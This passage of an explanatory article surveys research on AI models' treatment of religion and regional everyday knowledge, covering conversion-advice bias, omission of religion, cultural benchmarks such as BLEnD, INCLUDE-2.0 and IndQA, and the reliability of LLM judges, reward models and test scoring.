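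On average, the models' treatment of Buddhism looks even, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and others strongly disfavored it. For nine of the 14 categories, the models disagreed too much for the researchers to report a common tendency. Atheism ranked low, and Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reported a "negative bias" against it. However, the models on average encouraged people both to become atheists and to stop being atheists, though they encouraged stopping more strongly. By contrast, they discouraged people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged members to leave.

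The models never openly promoted a religion, and most answers were moderate. But for five of the categories, including Buddhism and atheism, at least five of the six most closely studied models took a strong position (a score of 1, 2, 6 or 7) in at least a tenth of their answers. Claude models tended to discourage any change of religion, and the others to encourage it. Israelsen and colleagues consider either tendency defensible if a model applies it to everyone.

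The paper does not conclude that uneven advice is biased, because religions differ in what they demand of members and some do not seek converts. But David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University who leads the wider project, called the unevenness "not defensible" in an interview with Sinai and Synapses.

The case of the Jehovah's Witnesses is the hardest to judge. GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant who felt drawn to them that they shun former members. The practice is real, and a friend who knew of it would probably mention it too. But shunning affects people who leave, so it is at least as good a reason to caution a lifelong Witness, and the models generally encouraged lifelong Witnesses to leave. The pattern looks more like an overall judgment of the religion than a weighing of the risks to each person. Grok's answers on Catholicism and Buddhism are easier to fault, since no difference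 between the two religions explains why it talked about grace to one seeker and tourism to the other.

The study is limited because it gave the models no other information about the user and worded every question in nearly the same way. A smaller check with three models and four categories found that rewording the question shifted the scores but did not drastically change how the religions compared. Other kinds of tests have found models favoring other religions. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites one study in which Christianity won a disproportionate share of debates that models staged between religions, and others in which models portrayed Hinduism more favorably than Islam or overrepresented Hinduism in stories about Indian life.

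### How often models mention religion

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) examined whether models leave religion out of their answers. They asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness, marriage and honesty. None of the questions is openly about religion. One asks how to support a mother who has lost her child.

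The models mentioned religion in about 8% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each answer from 0 (no religious content) to 4 (mainly religious). The researchers then changed every grade above 0 to 1, so the average rating of 0.084 is the share of answers with any religious content. An answer that mentioned prayer or a rabbi once in a list of suggestions counted the same as one that was mainly religious.

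In practice the grading may have been stricter than that. When one user asked what to do after a year of mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor" in serious cases. The paper gives this as an example of an answer with no religious content, though the mention of a spiritual advisor could reasonably have counted.

For comparison, 1,125 American adults rated how much they expected an answer to each question to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. Axios and Deseret News (2026) reported the results by topic.

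| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The gap is wide everywhere, but the study's design made it wider. Wingate and colleagues first filtered real chat transcripts for questions to which a good answer would probably involve religion or spirituality. They later narrowed a set of 343 questions to the 150 on which the models and the public differed most. The 8% therefore comes from questions picked to show omission, and models may well mention religion more often in ordinary use.

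The survey answers are also weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The average rating was around 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "maybe". The instructions described questions that might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", so respondents did not say what they wanted from a chatbot. People might expect a neighbor to mention church but prefer that a chatbot didn't. The researchers point out that expectations and behavior are not directly comparable. It is more telling that the models' mentions of religion followed people's expectations only weakly (a correlation of 0.26). When models did bring up religion, it was often not where people most expected it.

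According to the paper's summary, models mention religion more readily on abstract questions about death and meaning than on practical ones about grief or marriage. The figures by topic show the opposite, with 16% for grief and 3% for existential questions, and one passage in the paper's results agrees with them. The summary may describe the original 343 questions, while the figures cover only the worst mismatches, a selection that would have removed the abstract questions on which models did mention religion. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the claim that models treat religion as philosophy and not as practical help is best left aside.

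The conversion and omission studies come from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of researchers at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. According to Sinai and Synapses, the idea came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Of the 150 questions, 26 come from Latter-day Saint materials and none were supplied by a Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organization. This bears on which questions seemed to call for religion, but it doesn't invalidate the counts, which anyone can repeat.

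### Is silence neutral?

Many people would say that models are right to keep quiet about religion. Someone who asks how to comfort a bereaved colleague has not said what either of them believes. A suggestion to pray may strike an atheist as preaching, and a pastor is the wrong person for a Muslim. Anyone who wants a religious answer can ask for one, and asking works. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), an evangelical test of 46 models, found that scores on ethical questions changed significantly when the question included words such as "according to Christianity". In a Pew Research Center survey, 73% of Americans said that AI should play no part in advising people about their faith in God, though such advice is much more intrusive than mentioning a chaplain to a mourner.

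The reply is that advice always steers the people who follow it, even if no one means it to. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that models send grieving people to friends, family and books but not to a pastor, a rabbi or an imam. He considers secular rationalism a principled position but not a neutral one. He also fears that religion will gradually disappear from online discussion if chatbots never raise it. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion interviewed by Brown (2026) in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, said more broadly that "there is no neutral activity online when it comes to AI."

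This reply is convincing for questions about where to turn for help. If an answer already lists a therapist, a friend and a support group, leaving out clergy is a choice, and adding them would take only a few words. The reply is much weaker for questions of fact. Wingate and colleagues count it as an omission that GPT-5.4 gave the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation narratives, but most people who ask that question want the number. The fear that religion will fade from online discussion is also still only a prediction, since neither study tracked what users did with the advice.

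The silence is also probably not a deliberate policy. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on how their models should behave, and they suspect the silence is a side effect of training. Wingate said he would accept a clearly written policy even if he disagreed with it. The consortium, CEFE-AI (2026), describes its work as "not a proselytizing effort" and quotes OpenAI's statement that an assistant should assist humanity and not shape it, though the same statement could be used to defend silence.

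Wingate suggests that a model add one sentence offering to explore religious perspectives if the user would like. For a question about grief, this seems a sensible compromise because it leaves the choice to the user. But Graham and Noble complain that models already answer basic questions of theology and ethics with an unhelpful pluralism, and a general offer of "religious perspectives" is pluralistic too.

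Mentioning religion more often would not necessarily make a model treat religions more fairly. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more than other models did, and its advice on conversion was also the most partial. If a model with Grok's bias toward Catholicism began raising religion with every mourner, that bias would reach people who had never asked about religion.

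## How well do models know everyday life in particular regions?

How much a model knows about daily life depends heavily on the place. In one test, researchers collected local people's answers to everyday questions and checked whether models gave the same ones. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, matched the local answers on 85% of questions about Singapore in English and 31% of questions about Morocco in Arabic. Newer models do well on questions from local exams around the world, but even their scores are at least 11 points lower on regional facts that appear mainly in local sources.

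### Food, festivals and manners

The figures for Singapore and Morocco come from an extended version of BLEnD, the usual test of everyday knowledge. For the original *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. Five people from each of 16 countries and regions gave short answers, and a model's answer counts as correct if any of the five gave it too.

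Sixteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, were asked about everyday life in different regions in the local language. Their average scores were 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 42% for North Korea, 21% for northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. GPT-4, the best of these models, scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. Both sets of questions were in Korean, so a poor grasp of the language can't explain that gap.

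Models did worse on food and holidays than on work and education. Reviewers judged nearly half of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypes. The model also kept answering questions about food in West Java, Indonesia, with "seblak", one of the region's most famous dishes. This mistake is hard for an outsider to notice because the dish is real.

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test for a research competition, adding answers from 17 more combinations of language and place. It reports results on the new sets separately because developers may have trained recent models on the old ones. On the new sets, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5% when it wrote short answers and 92.7% when it chose from four options.

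Multiple choice is easier partly because the wrong options are answers from other countries. A model picking out the Bulgarian breakfast may only need to recognize that the other three are foreign. But the short-answer scores are probably too low, because a program marks answers by comparing their words with those of five people, who can't list everything their neighbors eat. When one team in the competition asked people to regrade its system's Persian answers, they scored them 18 points higher than the program had. The top-ranked team used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and gave it passages about each region to read, yet its average was the same 59.5%, which also suggests that the marking holds scores down.

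However, strict marking is unlikely to explain the differences between places. Even with all the questions in English, GPT-4.1 scored 85% on Singapore, 72% on Australia and 43% on Morocco.

Unlike BLEnD, CARE covers manners. Guo and colleagues scored models' answers about social norms out of 10. DeepSeek-V3 got about 9 for Chinese, Arab and Japanese norms alike. GPT-4o got 8.7, 8.8 and 7.7 respectively, while Llama 3.3 70B got 7.3, 7.1 and 4.8. The best models of 2024 did well, though GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own. People have written far more about manners in China or Japan than in northern Nigeria, so models may do much worse in less documented regions.

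### Local law and local facts

Driving tests and licensing exams are a ready source of questions about local rules. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions from school, professional and licensing exams in 44 languages. GPT-4o answered about 77% of a balanced sample correctly. The researchers sorted the questions by the subject of the exam they came from rather than one by one, so the score doesn't separate knowledge of a famous battle from knowledge of an obscure one.

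A new version, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, November 2026), does separate them. It uses more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, which GPT-5.5 sorted by how the answer relates to the place. The table gives scores for questions in their original language, where guessing would yield 25%. Qwen 3 32B is an older model from Alibaba that anyone can download.

| Kind of question | Example | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3 32B |
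|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | A law of physics | 81.1% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 64.3% |
| Answer depends on the country | The voting age | 77.7% | 76.2% | 75.9% | 54.6% |
| Well-documented fact about a place | A major historical event | 86.4% | 86.1% | 83.3% | 62.7% |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | A traditional instrument | 75.2% | 72.5% | 67.0% | 43.1% |

The three leading models gave wrong answers to nearly a quarter of the questions about local rules and other matters that vary by country. As with religious law, errors could be more common when a model has to answer without a list of options. But the averages give every language equal weight, from Spanish to Ewe, and speakers of the larger languages probably see fewer mistakes.

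All four models did worst on facts found mainly in local sources. This partly follows from how the group was defined, since GPT-5.5 put a question in it if it judged that major English reference works would not cover the answer. However, people who independently sorted a sample of the questions agreed with GPT-5.5 on 76% of them, so the labels are reasonably sound.

The gaps are concentrated in certain countries. Romanou and colleagues call a question about a region "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, as a group, did no better than chance on it in either the original language or English. Overall, 13.6% of regional questions were dark, but the share was more than 30% in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Most of the 23 models were open, however, and the study included only four commercial ones. Four correct answers out of 23 is 17%, which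 is below chance, so a question could count as dark even if all four commercial models answered it correctly. This makes the measure a better guide to where knowledge is scarce than to what the leading models lack.

### OpenAI's test for India

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark for India, ChatGPT's second-largest market. It has 2,278 questions, which 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed. The experts include a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. They wrote in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten domains:

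- architecture and design
- arts and culture
- everyday life
- food and cuisine
- history
- law and ethics
- literature and linguistics
- media and entertainment
- religion and spirituality
- sports and recreation

For each question, experts also wrote an ideal answer and a list of things that an answer should include or avoid. Each item is worth points based on its importance. A model judge checks each answer against the list, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

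In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model, in Tamil, why families let a pot of rice and milk boil over at Pongal, the Tamil harvest festival. The model's whole answer is that the overflowing pot is a Tamil custom that stands for abundance.

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the overflow stands for abundance | 5 | 5 |
| Explains that the family is thanking the sun for the harvest | 3 | 0 |
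| Mentions the shout of "Pongalo Pongal" as the pot boils over | 1 | 0 |
| Does not describe the custom as common to all of India | 1 | 1 |

The answer scores 6 out of 10, or 60%. A fluent answer that explained the custom as a Tamil symbol of purity would score 10%, because it would earn only the last point. Since answers can earn partial credit, an overall score of 35% means that a model earned about a third of the points, not that a third of its answers were right.

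GPT-5 had the highest score when IndQA launched, at 34.9%, according to Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.3%, Grok 4 28.5%, OpenAI's o3 28.1%, GPT-4o 20.3% and GPT-4 Turbo 12.1%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and IndQA scores for newer ones are hard to find. The scores combine all ten domains, so a model could do much better or worse on religion than it does overall.

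AI CERTs, a training company, reports scores in the mid-40s for Hindi and Hinglish but below 20% for Bengali and Telugu. Each language has its own questions, so the lower Bengali score may only mean that the Bengali experts wrote harder ones. OpenAI warns against comparing languages for this reason.

The low scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use either, because the experts set out to write difficult questions and OpenAI kept only those that most of the models it tested failed to answer acceptably. It tested each question on its own GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, in some cases, GPT-5.

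OpenAI would have ended up with a test of 2,278 questions on which its models scored badly whether they had failed 2,278 of 20,000 draft questions (11%) or 2,278 of 2,500 (91%). Even the true failure rate on the drafts would be a poor guide to how often the models fail ordinary users, who mostly don't ask questions that experts designed to be hard.

The selection also makes it harder to compare models from different companies. If two equally good models fail on different questions and developers use one of them to choose the questions, the test will contain more of that model's failures than the other's. OpenAI acknowledges that this could put its models at a disadvantage, so GPT-5 may be ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro despite their near tie. The rise from 12% to 35% among OpenAI's own models probably reflects real improvement, because GPT-4 Turbo scored lowest even though it played no part in choosing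 the questions.

### Does the language of the question matter?

The quality of a model's answers can change with the language of the question, even when the question has nothing to do with culture. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 questions asking for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate them from English into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Five small and mid-sized models answered each question ten times in every language, and a language model scored the answers out of 5.

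All five models did best in English. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were generally worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the judge was simply harsher on Hindi text, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi answers really were worse.

The language also affected which culture the answers drew on. The judge read the answers in English translation and could usually match them to the culture of the original language. For example, it classed most answers to Hindi questions as Indian. Jain and Chopra argue that this change of context affects the quality of the answers, but their experiment doesn't establish that. Advice on saving money that mentions Indian banks may be just what a Hindi speaker needs, and the lower scores could come from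 weaker Hindi alone. The results cover only small and mid-sized models, but the problem persists in the largest ones. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that "output quality varies by language."

Models often answer questions about a particular culture better in the local language than in English. Guo and colleagues translated CARE's questions into English and found that models generally did better with the Chinese, Arabic and Japanese originals. The advantage was clearest for Chinese culture and for questions about language, proverbs and slang. It was smaller for social norms and common sense, and sometimes models did better in English.

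Google searches followed a similar pattern. Searches in English found better pages on everyday matters, such as whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is for the film or the trailers. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because locals rarely write down what everyone around them knows, while foreigners ask about it online.

*Alignment Veto*, a study of Middle Eastern languages, found instead that models did better in English. Both findings can be right, because the effect varies between models. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, all four commercial models scored 4 to 10 points higher on regional questions when asked in the original language, but 18 of 20 open models scored higher in English, by up to 11 points. A model can probably draw on what people have written in a language only if it reads that language well. The original BLEnD results fit this explanation, since models did better in the local language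 when it was Spanish or Chinese, but better in English when it was Amharic, Azerbaijani or Sundanese.

The effect also varies between countries that share a language. In the extended BLEnD test, GPT-4.1 did better in Arabic than in English on questions about Egypt (65% against 58%) and Saudi Arabia (61% against 54%), but much worse in Arabic on Morocco (31% against 43%). Moroccans' everyday words often differ from standard Arabic, so a program that compares words may have marked some correct answers wrong. On Ecuador, GPT-4.1 scored 8 points higher in English, while the top-ranked team's system, built on GPT-5.2, scored 11 points higher in Spanish. A study of one model in one or two countries could therefore easily find better results in either language.

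Part of the commercial models' advantage in the original language may come from poor translation. GPT-5.5 translated the *INCLUDE-2.0* questions into English, and people did not check all of the translations. The next table shows how many more points each model scored in the original language than in English. A minus sign means the model did better in English.

| Kind of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3 32B |
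|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | −7.3 |
| Answer depends on the country | 8.0 | 4.6 | 8.2 | −3.6 |
| Well-documented fact about a place | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.1 | −9.9 |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | 11.9 | 9.1 | 6.2 | −2.0 |

Local knowledge can't help with a law of physics, so the gains in the first row probably come from mistakes in the translations. If translation lowered scores by the same amount on the other questions, the three commercial models would still gain 5 to 6 points on facts found mainly in local sources. The true gain may be smaller, because the names of dishes and instruments are harder to translate than physics terms.

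Claude Opus 4.7 gained most on questions whose answer depends on the country. This is probably because a question in Greek about the speed limit suggests that the driver is in Greece, while the same question in English could come from anywhere. An immigrant in Athens who asks a chatbot about traffic rules in English would therefore benefit from naming the country.

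## How far can the test scores be trusted?

Test scores are a good guide to large differences between models, such as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 3 Flash on the Qur'an, but a poor guide to small differences, the quality of a single answer, or mistakes that only a local reader would notice. How much a score means depends on the question format, who marks the answers, how refusals are scored, and how many questions there are.

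### What each format measures

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but they only show whether a model can recognize an answer. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 296 questions about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, once with four options and once asking for an explanation in two to four sentences. With options, Llama 3.3 70B got 99.0% right in English. But when a native speaker graded the models' explanations on a sample of 59 questions, most models showed a severe lack of accurate cultural knowledge, even in English.

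A near-perfect score on such a specialized subject is suspicious. The wrong options include Western customs and generalizations about Africa. A model may be able to rule these out without knowing, for example, how an Igbo family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts.

Technical settings can distort a score too. GPT-OSS 20B returned nothing for 11,826 of its 19,536 multiple-choice prompts, largely because its reasoning used up the length limit, and Uzor and colleagues had to count the missing answers as wrong. The larger GPT-OSS 120B had the same problem on 5,640 prompts. When the researchers raised its limit and asked again, it gave a valid choice every time.

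Free-text answers have to be marked against a reference answer, and any answer key can be incomplete. The law questions in *IslamicMMLU* all come from one encyclopedia. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the benchmark's coverage of minority opinions within each school, regional variations and contemporary legal reasoning, so a model that gave a respectable minority opinion could be marked wrong.

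Some test questions rest on false assumptions. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, asks about the main Thanksgiving dish in northern Nigeria and how people there celebrate Halloween, although they celebrate neither holiday. Models averaged only 21% on that region, and questions like these may explain part of the low score.

Expert grading criteria can catch omissions that a simple right-or-wrong mark would hide. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic finance and Islamic law, has criteria for grading fatwas, which are scholars' answers to questions about religious law. An answer can earn up to four of the ten points for the central ruling and its justification, but a bare "forbidden" earns at most one of those four, even if it is correct. Up to two more points are for conditions and exceptions, which matter because an exception may reverse the ruling for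 the person asking. The weights are debatable, though, because a well-written answer with the wrong ruling could still earn two points for clarity and directness, as many as an answer can earn for getting every condition and exception right.

Comparing a model's answers with opinion surveys can show that the model leans toward one group's views, which no single answer would reveal, but it can't show whether the answers are true. If most people in a country misremember a rule of their own religion, a model that makes the same mistake will match the survey well.

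### Can a language model grade the answers?

The best evidence that models can be trusted as judges comes from CARE, where GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers. When two groups of native speakers rated the same answers, their ratings correlated at between 0.89 and 0.93. GPT-4o therefore agreed with native speakers about as well as they agreed with each other.

However, GPT-4o had favorable conditions. Guo and colleagues gave it a human reference answer, so it mainly had to compare two texts. They had also left out the most divisive questions. The dataset's answers came from nine models of very different ability, which tends to raise a correlation because terrible answers are easy to tell from excellent ones.

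A high correlation also doesn't mean that the grades are right. A judge that scored every answer two points higher than the annotators did would still correlate perfectly with their ratings. Kendall's tau, another of the paper's measures, compares how the judge and the annotators order pairs of answers. It was 0.73, which means that, leaving ties aside, they ordered about 87% of pairs the same way. That is good enough for comparing two models' averages over many questions. The 13% they ordered the opposite way is more worrying if developers use the judge to create preference pairs, because a pair records only which answer is better.

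Model judges did much worse in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) had three small judge models rate texts by six other models for grammar, coherence and correct language, on a scale of 1 to 5. Three native speakers rated a sample of the texts. The judge models' averages ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, while the native speakers' ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. The table shows the averages for correct language.

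| Model that wrote the texts | Model judges | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.16 | 1.70 |

The narrow range makes large improvements look small, but the wrong order is a more serious problem. The judges put GPT-2 base first, while the native speakers put it second to last. Across individual texts, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correct language, and the correlation for correct language could easily be due to chance. The judges were far smaller than GPT-4o, the native speakers rated only 9 to 23 texts per model, and the study didn't test cultural knowledge. The study gives good reason to distrust small judges in Bashkir, but it doesn't show how the leading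 models would do.

Larger judges also make mistakes. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covers language teaching in ten African languages, GPT-5.2 generally gave lower scores than native speakers did, and the disagreement was larger in Yoruba and Zulu than in some of the other languages. If a judge is harsher in one language than another, a low score may reflect the judge's weakness rather than the model's. Uzor and colleagues found that model judges agreed with their human grader about the quality of the language but failed to assess whether the cultural content was true. Such a judge would pass fluent but wrong answers, which are the most likely to mislead a user.

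*JuICE* (2026) tested how well newer judges find cultural and linguistic errors in longer texts. It had models write stories, suggest ideas and give advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two models marked passages that seemed wrong, and native speakers checked every mark. One story sent a character in Bangladesh to a coffee shop, when a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another used jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

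| Judge | Share of errors found | Share of flagged passages that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 55% |

No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. The judges did worst on subtle errors, like the jasmine, though a list of error types with examples helped. A passage counted as an error only if all the native speakers who checked it agreed, so some of the judges' false alarms may have been real errors that people disagreed about. Marking the exact passage is also harder than grading a whole answer. Even so, a developer who relied on one of these judges to check stories for Indonesian readers would miss at least half of the errors those readers noticed.

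Models that grade answers about religious texts differ in how strict they are. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of classical Islamic scholarship, had a reviewer trained in Islamic Studies compare five candidate judges on 20 questions. GPT-5.2 analyzed answers well but tolerated some departures from the source text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was stricter about wording. The benchmark used both. When their scores were far apart, it added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had agreed best with the reviewer. This is a sensible precaution, but 20 questions are very few for choosing judges.

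*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports that its judge matched human labels on 79% of 200 answers in Arabic and English. The human annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes were probably on answers that people also found hard to label.

A judge can be useful for ranking models even if many of its individual grades are wrong, because the errors partly cancel out over many answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a translation study in which judges were 83% to 88% accurate when comparing whole systems but only about 51% to 55% accurate on individual segments. But grading more answers doesn't cancel out errors that all run in one direction. A judge that consistently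 overlooks false cultural claims will still favor models that make them fluently.

### Judges used in training

Some kinds of preference tuning, though not DPO, train a model to produce answers that a separate reward model scores highly. A judge's mistake in a test makes the score misleading, but a reward model's mistake can also affect how the trained model behaves.

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 8,576 questions covering ten cultures. Each model had to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, so guessing would give 25%. The best, Qwen3-235B, got 76.5%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 75.9%. The best model designed only to output scores got 73.0%.

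The reward models did best on safety and worst on values. The questions about values came from an international opinion survey and may not have one right answer for a whole culture, so some of the "errors" may be debatable. On the other hand, the researchers produced the wrong answers by giving models reference material that didn't match the question, and those answers may be easier to reject than a subtle mistake about the right culture.

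Zhang and colleagues then changed the answers to see what the scores depended on. They altered the central cultural fact in some answers. In others, they kept the fact but removed the name of the culture, rephrased the sentence or translated it. The best reward models' scores changed mainly when the facts were altered, while weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits. A chatbot trained with a weak reward model could therefore learn to write "in Arab culture" more often without becoming more accurate about it.

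A reward model's score on the test seems to predict how well a chatbot trained with it will do on cultural questions. The researchers trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models, and the reward models' scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the chatbots' results on cultural tests, compared with less than 10% for scores on a translated general-purpose test.

Training a small Qwen reward model to write out cultural criteria before choosing an answer raised its score from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions. But an existing method reached 75.5% when retrained in a comparable way, so much of the gain probably came from the training data rather than the new method.

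### Scoring "I don't know"

Most tests count an abstention as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions about religious law.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Plain accuracy | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| Model B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55% | 40 |

Model A is more accurate than model B, but it also gives 25 more false answers. If a right answer earns one point and a false answer loses *c* points, A scores 60 − 40*c* and B scores 55 − 15*c*. B scores higher whenever *c* is more than 0.2, that is, whenever a false answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

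The penalty also determines when a model should answer. If a model is right with probability *p* and loses *c* points for a wrong answer, it scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, it should always guess. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and 80% with a penalty of four. A high penalty makes sense for a question about whether a divorce is valid, but not for one about a festival's usual snacks.

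Counting only the questions a model answered would create the opposite problem. Model B would get 79%, but a model that answered one easy question and declined the other 99 would get 100%. The safest course is to publish how many answers were right, wrong and declined, so that readers can apply their own penalty. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* labels answers in these three ways, but its main measure is still the percentage correct, and Model A would win by that measure.

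### How many questions are enough?

A test's questions are a sample of those people might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a test with *n* questions and an accuracy of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table gives the margin for a model that gets half the questions right.

| Number of questions | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points |
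| 150 | ±8 points |
| 600 | ±4 points |
| 2,278 (the size of IndQA) | ±2 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. CARE's test sets have 150 questions per culture, with 30 in each category. CARE grades answers from 1 to 10, so these exact margins don't apply, but its scores for a single category are still much less certain than its overall scores. Scores for the smallest groups are hardly worth comparing. Only seven of the Arabic questions concern an area smaller than a country, so GPT-4o's average of 7.43 on them could change a lot with a few new questions.

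Two models are easier to compare when they are tested on the same questions, because only the questions that just one of them gets right matter. Suppose that out of 150 questions, the first model alone is right on 14 and the second alone is right on 6. The first leads by about 5 percentage points. But if the models were equally good, each of those 20 questions would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck.

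The margin of error covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for wrong reference answers or a biased judge. IndQA's margin is small, but it doesn't account for the effect of OpenAI keeping the questions its own models had failed.

### Do people agree about culture?

Reporting separate scores for different kinds of cultural knowledge assumes that people can tell the kinds apart. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Culture Funnel* while labeling the data that developers use to train and test models. They used the four ways of framing culture (knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias) from *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, plus labels for general cultural content and no cultural content. Three people labeled a sample in each language. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and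 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, below 0.667, a common minimum for acceptable agreement. The same people agreed much better about geography in every language except Korean, with values from 0.71 to 0.94.

People seem to agree more about whether an answer is good than about what kind of culture it involves. CARE's native speakers reached alphas of 0.84 to 0.92 when they rated answers, though agreement was easier because the dataset lacks divisive questions. An overall score is therefore more trustworthy than a claim that a model is better at, say, cultural dynamics than at cultural preferences.

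*Hire Your Anthropologist!* goes further and questions how researchers build the tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 well-known ones and described six recurring faults:

- Many draw on Reddit, X or Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, urban and male.
- Some treat a country as a single culture.
- A few annotators stand in for a whole community.
- Survey scales reduce moral judgments to a number.
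- The majority's answer counts as correct, even where people disagree.
- Questions leave out the situation that would determine how a person behaves.

The paper's evidence for the fifth fault is strong. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of judgments about everyday behavior, gathered explanations that showed varied reasoning but still trained models on the most common answers. If 55 of 100 people in a town consider a custom polite and 45 consider it rude, a test built this way rewards a model for answering "polite" and marks it down for answering "rude."

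Some of the paper's judgments of individual tests are less reliable. For example, the paper criticizes LLM-GLOBE, a test of cultural values, for treating a few annotators as representative of a culture, but its summary table doesn't list that fault for the test. The paper also includes no experiments, so it doesn't show that models would rank differently on tests without these faults.

AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that researchers work with anthropologists and local communities from the start, record disagreements as part of the data, and accept more than one answer where people differ. FiqhQA already does something similar by giving each of the four Sunni schools its own reference answer. This is fairly easy for schools of law, which have names and written rulings, but much harder for a question such as how to greet an elder, because researchers would first have to find out which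 groups disagree.

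## Why do models fail on these questions?

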